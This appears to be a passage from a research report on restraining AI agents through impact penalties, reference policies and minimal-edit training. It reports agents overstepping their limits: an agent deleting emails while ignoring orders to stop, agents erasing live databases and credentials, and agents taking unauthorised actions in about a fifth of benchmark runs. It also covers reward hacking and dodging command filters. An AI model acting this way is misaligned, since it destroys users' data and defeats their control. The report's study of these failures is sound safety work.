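Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. If three models assign an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator uses 0, and an agent with a finite KL limit can't take that action. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models describes the person correctly, the agent is guaranteed to be at least as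 close to the person as it is to the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent may need help often at first.

### Comparing the situations that actions lead to

A series of ordinary-looking actions can also lead to an unusual state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for instance, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual each time stays close to normal treatment at every step, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore compare how often the agent and the reference policy reach each state and take each action there. This discounted frequency is called an occupancy measure, μ.

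They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. In the motorway simulation described earlier, average speed is a good guide to journey times while people drive normally. It stops being one when a car blocks the slip road, which people hardly ever do. If the agent only visits states that the reference policy also visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

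Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, and each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent improves the proxy reward by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the agent could do worse than the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this formula into a training penalty and tested it on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, so smaller negative numbers are better:

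| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

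The new penalty closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the blood-sugar task, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. Most of the improvement in the blood-sugar task came from comparing occupancy rather than from using χ², since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. For the language model, which writes one answer and stops, comparing actions and comparing occupancy are equivalent. The difference should matter more for models that use tools over many steps.

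The results show how well each penalty can work at its best strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. But the χ² penalty on occupancy worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Their lower limit on the true gain is

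r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the second formula guarantees a true gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Across five environments, agents trained with this method had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Both methods rely on an estimate of r. If the designer thinks r is 0.8 but it is really 0.3, then for a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.5, the true gain guaranteed by the second formula is about −0.37 instead of about 0.38.

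### How much restraint to apply

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a class of methods that select answers by proxy reward, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If it rises and then starts to fall, more optimisation will not make it recover. A designer who can measure the true reward could therefore stop at the peak. But *MONA* (2025) points out that the right amount of optimisation is hard to judge if overseers can't recognise an exploit.

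The theory of the best possible policy also leaves out effects of the training process, so two training runs with the same theoretical endpoint can differ in how much they exploit the reward. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one and continue training. In theory, doing this k times should lead to the same policy as using a penalty k times weaker from the start. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

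Another option is to correct the reward instead of restraining the agent. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers and finds that a KL penalty is then unnecessary. This approach is only as reliable as the correction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends using both, because restraint can't repair an unreliable reward and a better reward may still fail under extreme optimisation.

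### Aiming for a target

An aspiration-based agent aims for a target set by its designer instead of maximising anything. If the target is to collect 40 litres of water on average, the agent chooses actions that make the expected total 40 litres. A satisficer would also accept 4,000 litres, but for an aspiration-based agent overshooting is as much a failure as falling short.

One version of the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action, and keeps its target at the same relative position within that range. Suppose the agent starts a pump that could collect between 20 and 60 litres on average, and its target is 40, the midpoint. The pump is equally likely to turn out weak, with a range of 10 to 30, or strong, with a range of 30 to 90. The agent changes its target to 20 if the pump is weak or 60 if it is strong, so the average is still 40.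 If no single action fits the target, the agent randomises between one that would fall short and one that would overshoot. This procedure always meets the target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is attainable.

An agent can meet a target on average and still follow a bad plan. Suppose the target is a 0.999 chance of filling the cauldron, and building the workforce succeeds with probability 0.9999. The agent could build the workforce about 99.9 per cent of the time and do nothing otherwise. It would meet the target exactly and nearly always flood the workshop. The advantage of a target is that there are usually many policies that meet it, whereas few achieve a maximum. From the policies that meet the target, the designer can choose one with little randomness, few side effects or a close resemblance to what people do.

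### Reference policies compared with impact penalties

The methods rely on different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | A baseline, a deviation measure and a strength | The agent makes a measured change only if the reward outweighs the penalty |
| Quantilizer | A reference policy and q | Expected harm per choice is at most 1/q times the reference policy's |
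| KL penalty | A reference policy and β | Plans that the reference policy never follows remain impossible |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | A reference policy and an estimate of r | A lower limit on the change in true reward |
| Aspiration | A target and an accurate model of the world | The right result on average |

A good reference policy can supply information about human values that impact measures lack. In the chemical plant example, a quantilizer that imitated responsible engineers would rarely choose the toxic reaction, because the engineers would rarely choose it. It could also capture large amounts of carbon dioxide if the engineers would. But a reference policy passes on people's bad habits too. If most people leave the door open on a windy day, an agent that imitates them will do the same.

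Reference policies are less useful for tasks that people can't do, because they limit all unusual plans, brilliant or disastrous. If trusted chemists would design a working drug in one in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will succeed at most one time in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow somewhat better performance than people can manage, but not the best a superhuman system could achieve. An impact penalty allows any method of finding the drug, however strange, as long as its measured side effects are small.

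## Getting minimal changes from language-model agents

Some of the difficulties of penalising impact in the physical world don't arise with language-model agents that edit files and run commands. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The natural baseline is the repository as the agent found it, because the agent can work on its own copy, where nobody else makes changes. A program can list every altered line, and the programmer can restore any of them.

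These advantages apply only to changes inside the repository. An agent with a command line can also send messages, delete databases and read passwords, and if it leaks information, restoring the repository's files does not undo the leak.

### Unrequested deletions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the agent began deleting emails and ignored Yue's orders to stop. It had behaved well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The instruction to wait had apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as it condensed the contents of the larger inbox.

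Other agents have destroyed more valuable data. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the live database and backup of a company called PocketOS in 2026.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42 per cent of those cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the losses were at least partly permanent and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. Where the agent's reaction was recorded, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases. These figures cover only incidents that people chose to report, so they do not measure how often agents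 cause damage.

The causes also varied. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because "~" stands for the home directory on the command line. An agent that preferred small changes might have spared the code, but it could still have wiped the home directory, because it would have expected to delete only one file.

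### Actions the user did not authorise

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised on a harmless task. Qu and colleagues count an unauthorised action as overeager only if it changes something or reads sensitive data. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some live credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

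The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, which the researchers ran about 7,500 times with four agent products and six models. Each scenario had to be solvable without overstepping, and a scripted cautious agent had to trigger fewer violations than a scripted reckless one. Fixed rules checked each run for forbidden actions. A person re-examined 50 runs and found that the rules had missed no violations, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms.

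In a separate set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared two versions of each request. One included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, and the other was identical except that it left the statement out. The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped:

| Model | Limits stated | Limits left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
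| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers picked these scenarios by hand. In the main benchmark, where they also varied the wording, the files and the traps, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the limits helps, but the benefit in ordinary use may be much smaller than in the table.

The software around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The OpenHands figures for overstepping exclude runs that timed out. Across the models tested in both products, OpenHands still completed more tasks than Claude Code, at 74.8 per cent compared with 69.9 per cent.

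In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks beyond coding, such as office work, travel and shopping. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks, and listed the actions in each task that would go beyond what the user had authorised. They ran every task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2 per cent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations.

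The tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the one-in-five rate does not predict how often agents overstep in everyday use. The count also omits any excess that was not on the list. Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. Extra reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. Agents that completed their task overstepped in 19.1 per cent of runs, so competence did not prevent overstepping either. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings (17.6 per cent).

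More than a third of the violations came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. An impact penalty might miss many of these too, because it measures how much an agent changes, not whether it had permission. If a user lets an agent read a forum and it posts a harmless reply under the user's name, it has changed very little but has done something the user did not authorise.

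### Why the size of a patch misleads

Research on over-editing looks at tasks in which the agent is allowed to edit the code but may change too much of it. The simplest measure is the size of the patch, the set of changes the agent submits. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches from 28 automated repair systems with the developers' own fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from real Python projects. The median system's patches contained 122 per cent more changes than the developers'.

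Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested whether the extra changes were needed. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models and divided each into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests, counting a block as needed if the tests failed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. But 61 per cent of the extra edits were tests, 13 per cent were documentation and only 21 per cent were code. Outside test files, the agents changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. Leaving out the tests would have made the patches smaller but worse. When the researchers planted small bugs in the code, the agents' tests caught 68 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent for the existing tests in the same files.

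Judged by tests, an average of 11 per cent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 per cent in a developer's. This does not establish that agents are tidier, because the tests miss some behaviour that developers wanted. By the same measure, a third of the code blocks across all the developers' patches were unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore also checked whether undoing a block changed the program's behaviour in the way the developer's patch had. Under this stricter check, 3 per cent of the developers' blocks were unneeded, and the agents were 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better. But the stricter check favours developers because it treats their patches as the standard.

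The method can also misjudge blocks that depend on each other. If an agent adds the same safety check in two places, the tests still pass when either one is removed, so both count as unneeded even if the program needs one of them. If it adds a useless function and a line that calls it, removing the function alone breaks the program, so the function counts as needed.

Of the unneeded blocks of code that the researchers probed on SWE-bench Verified, 89 per cent changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on inputs that the tests didn't cover, so a reviewer can't skip them. More capable models did not reliably leave less unneeded code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, about 20 per cent of the code in an average patch was unneeded, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more of it.

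Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided the problem of deciding what was needed by planting the bugs themselves. They made one or two small changes to each of 400 working Python functions, so the smallest known fix was to reverse those changes. They measured excess editing as

e(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the broken code, G the known fix and M the model's version. The distance d is the number of tokens (words and symbols of code) that differ, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 200 tokens, the known fix changes 2 and the model changes 42, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. That is close to the average of 0.195 across 50 model settings. In one extreme case, GPT-5.4 repaired a one-line mistake by removing five lines and adding 60, most of which dealt with problems nobody had mentioned.

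This measure agrees well with human judgement. When three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, they found the one with less excess easier to review in 95 per cent of the cases they could decide. However, a large edit may be another valid fix. This was true of about 18 per cent of the repairs that could be classified in a check of 100 with a high excess.

### Requests that never end

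Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, studied what agents do when the work is already finished. They gave five models 60 clean Java programs. A simulated developer then asked ten times for more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) but never said what to improve. Standard measures of code quality improved mainly after the first request, so the researchers treated later edits as largely unnecessary.

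The models made no edit in 454 of the 3,000 turns, so they did sometimes stop, but usually late and often only briefly. On the 50 shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit after about three requests on average, while the three GPT models typically kept going until around the tenth. Before first stopping, the models changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. Opus then resumed and changed almost seven times the original length again. On the longer programs, it edited the code in 72 per cent of the turns in which it also indicated that no change was needed. (A keyword search identified those statements, so it may have misread some.)

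The user had asked for each round of these edits, so they were not overeager in Qu and colleagues' sense. The edits show that, under repeated requests, a model abandons its judgement that the code is good enough.

The choice of baseline also matters here. For each short program, GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 functions or other elements. Comparing the final program with the original misses these changes, although a reviewer who checked every version would have read each element twice. Jiang and colleagues included this wasted work by counting the changes at each turn.

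### Telling the agent what to leave alone

The easiest remedy is to ask for minimal changes. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, excess editing fell in all 50 model settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Instructions worked less well on harder problems. Luo and colleagues found that asking for minimal patches hardly reduced patch size in whole repositories. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to repair code in Verilog, a chip-design language, with minimal changes. The instruction raised the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix from 2 to 22 per cent, but lowered the share of correct repairs of any size from 70 to 56 per cent.

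A model may also lose or ignore an instruction. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports of a model not following an explicit rule. In 28 of these, the software had dropped the rule when it condensed a long session, as seems to have happened with Yue's inbox.

An agent can also ask before it acts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, but it may partly reflect which situations prompt an agent to ask. The simulated user answered every question and always refused proposals that exceeded the agent's authority. Real people tire of such questions, and Zhong and colleagues note that users often end up approving everything or turning the prompts off.

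### Training with a penalty for edits

Instructions and questions leave the agent's reward unchanged, so they are not impact penalties. Zhu and colleagues did train a language model with one. A repair that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned

0.1 − 1.0 × e(M)

This is the general formula from the start of the report, with the broken code as the baseline, the share of changed tokens as the deviation measure and a penalty strength of 1. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 earns 0.05. With an excess of 0.3 it earns −0.2, the same as a failure, so a larger rewrite scores worse than not fixing the bug.

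The designers knew exactly what change the task required, so they exempted it from the penalty, unlike the eggs in the omelette example. If the known fix changed 35 per cent of a function, then without the exemption even a perfect repair would earn 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25, and the model would score higher by failing. But nobody knows the smallest fix for a real bug in advance.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on kinds of bug that were not in its training data. With a reward for correctness alone, it fixed 73.5 per cent of them with an average excess of 0.189. With the edit penalty, it fixed 78.2 per cent with an excess of 0.050, and its general coding ability did not suffer. When trained instead to copy minimal fixes, it fixed 93 per cent of the familiar kinds of bug but only 46 per cent of the new ones. On real Java bugs, the edit penalty cut excess editing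 by almost half, although the model could fix only about 7 per cent of them with or without the penalty.

Ke and colleagues used a penalty that does not require a known fix. The model makes several attempts at each problem. If enough of them are correct, each correct attempt earns

1 − β · P

where P lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for attempts that change more of the original code than the other correct attempts do. Incorrect attempts earn 0. If β is below 1, a correct repair therefore always earns more than a failure, however large it is. The penalty is only relative, though. If every correct attempt rewrites the whole function, they all pay about the same amount.

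The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. "Small" means no larger than the reference fix:

| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

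Rewarding correctness alone made the model better at repairing code but also more likely to rewrite it, because the reward did not favour small repairs. The penalty reversed the increase in rewriting without reducing correctness.

Both experiments used short, separate pieces of code and measured change by the distance between two texts. This measure suits the goal of sparing reviewers unnecessary reading. It would not protect a company's data, because changing one symbol in a command can determine whether it deletes one customer's record or all of them. Overman and Bayati's penalty with an adjustable λ covers a wider range of actions, but it is used to select among a model's proposals, not to train the model.

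### Training with a list of forbidden actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalised particular actions instead of the amount of change. For example, fixed rules subtracted reward whenever an agent ran a destructive command and added a little when it took a required precaution. This is not strictly an impact penalty, because it has no baseline and protects only what the designers thought to list. In that respect it resembles the "dont-disturb" constraints that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994.

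On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents trained this way committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for success. They also took about three times as many productive actions, so they had not become passive. But both groups solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a capable agent.

The penalty must be combined with a reward for completing the task. In this kind of training, the model learns from differences between several attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts all fail and two of them include a destructive command, which carries a penalty of 1. The rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, so training favours the two harmless failures. If the model never succeeds, the easiest way for it to increase its reward is to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success, the agent's success rate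 fell to zero in every training run.

### Removing changes afterwards

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and trim its work. Goel and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified. In a self-audit, the model had to justify each part of its patch, and the parts it could not justify were dropped. In test-based pruning, a program undid each block and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. The table judges both by the stricter check:

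| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

For every 100 unneeded blocks, the self-audit removed about 36, along with 19 needed ones. Pruning removed about 67, but also 78 needed ones, mostly code for behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Pruning was possible for only 2,495 of the patches because the others had no suitable tests. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed hardly helped, because it had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

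Luo and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite patches more concisely. Patches from four repair systems had averaged 242 per cent more changes than the developers' patches, and the model reduced this excess to 4 per cent. The systems solved at least as many tasks as before, and one solved 42 more. Other ways of shrinking the patches, including prompts, reduced the number of solved tasks by between 49 and 217. But the model was trained to reduce size, and it may remove some changes worth keeping if the extra changes include as many tests as Goel and colleagues found.

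### Making changes reversible

Pruning a patch can't undo a deletion the agent has already made outside it. Many agent products try to block dangerous commands, but an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, since the filter checks a command's wording rather than its effect.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds all the agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the real files as they were until the user accepts the changes. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command altered and restore an earlier state if necessary. Comparing snapshots is much like using a stepwise baseline, except that the agent reads the difference from the disk instead of predicting it.

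In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent kept the changes because they seemed to serve its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99 per cent of the time, as often as on an ordinary filesystem, and interrupted the user less.

YoloFS makes large changes easier to correct, provided that somebody recognises them as mistakes, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer small changes, so it is not an impact penalty either. It also covers only files, so it can't restore a remote database or recall an email. To prevent a leak, it has to prompt the user for permission before the agent reads the secret.
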